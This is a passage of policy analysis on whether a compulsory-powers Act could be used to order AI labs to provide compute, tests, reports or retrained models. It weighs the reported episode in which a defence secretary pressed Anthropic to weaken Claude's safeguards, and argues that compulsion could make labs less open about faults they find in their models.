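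The fastest tools are better at stopping things than at producing good research. A law takes time to pass and implement, but the delay matters much less if Congress acts before an emergency. Congress could set the thresholds and powers in advance so that officials could use them within days of a warning.

### When the same powers remove safeguards

A legal order is the only one of these tools that works on a lab that has refused both money and persuasion. If a warning left only a few weeks to act, being able to compel a lab could matter more than the quality of the research. But in the most prominent attempt to use the Act's compulsory powers on an AI lab, the defence secretary wanted fewer safeguards.

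Orders to retrain a model for safety or for weapons would raise much the same legal questions. If a court ruled that the government could make Anthropic retrain Claude to be more honest, a later defence secretary could cite the ruling to try to make the company retrain Claude for autonomous weapons. A ruling that a retrained model was a new product the company need not supply would give labs some protection from both orders.

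Declining to use the Act for safety purposes would not protect models' safeguards, since Hegseth made his threat without any such precedent to rely on. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change a company's behaviour. Other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. Congress could do more to protect safeguards by amending the Act to allow orders for compute, tests and reports but prohibit any order that makes a lab weaken a model's safeguards.

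Orders for compute and information are also the least risky under present law, because they don't change the model. They would still help outside researchers and give officials earlier warning. Orders about how to train a model carry most of the risk, and officials are least able to specify what they want from them.

Compulsion could also make labs less open, which would hurt a safety programme that depends on them to report problems. In January 2026, Amodei explained to defence officials in detail where Claude could fail and why Anthropic wanted limits on its use. Within two months, the company had lost its government business. Lin called that retaliation for its public criticism, but the appeals court in Washington disagreed. Whichever court was right, another lab that found a serious fault in its model might now hesitate to tell the government.
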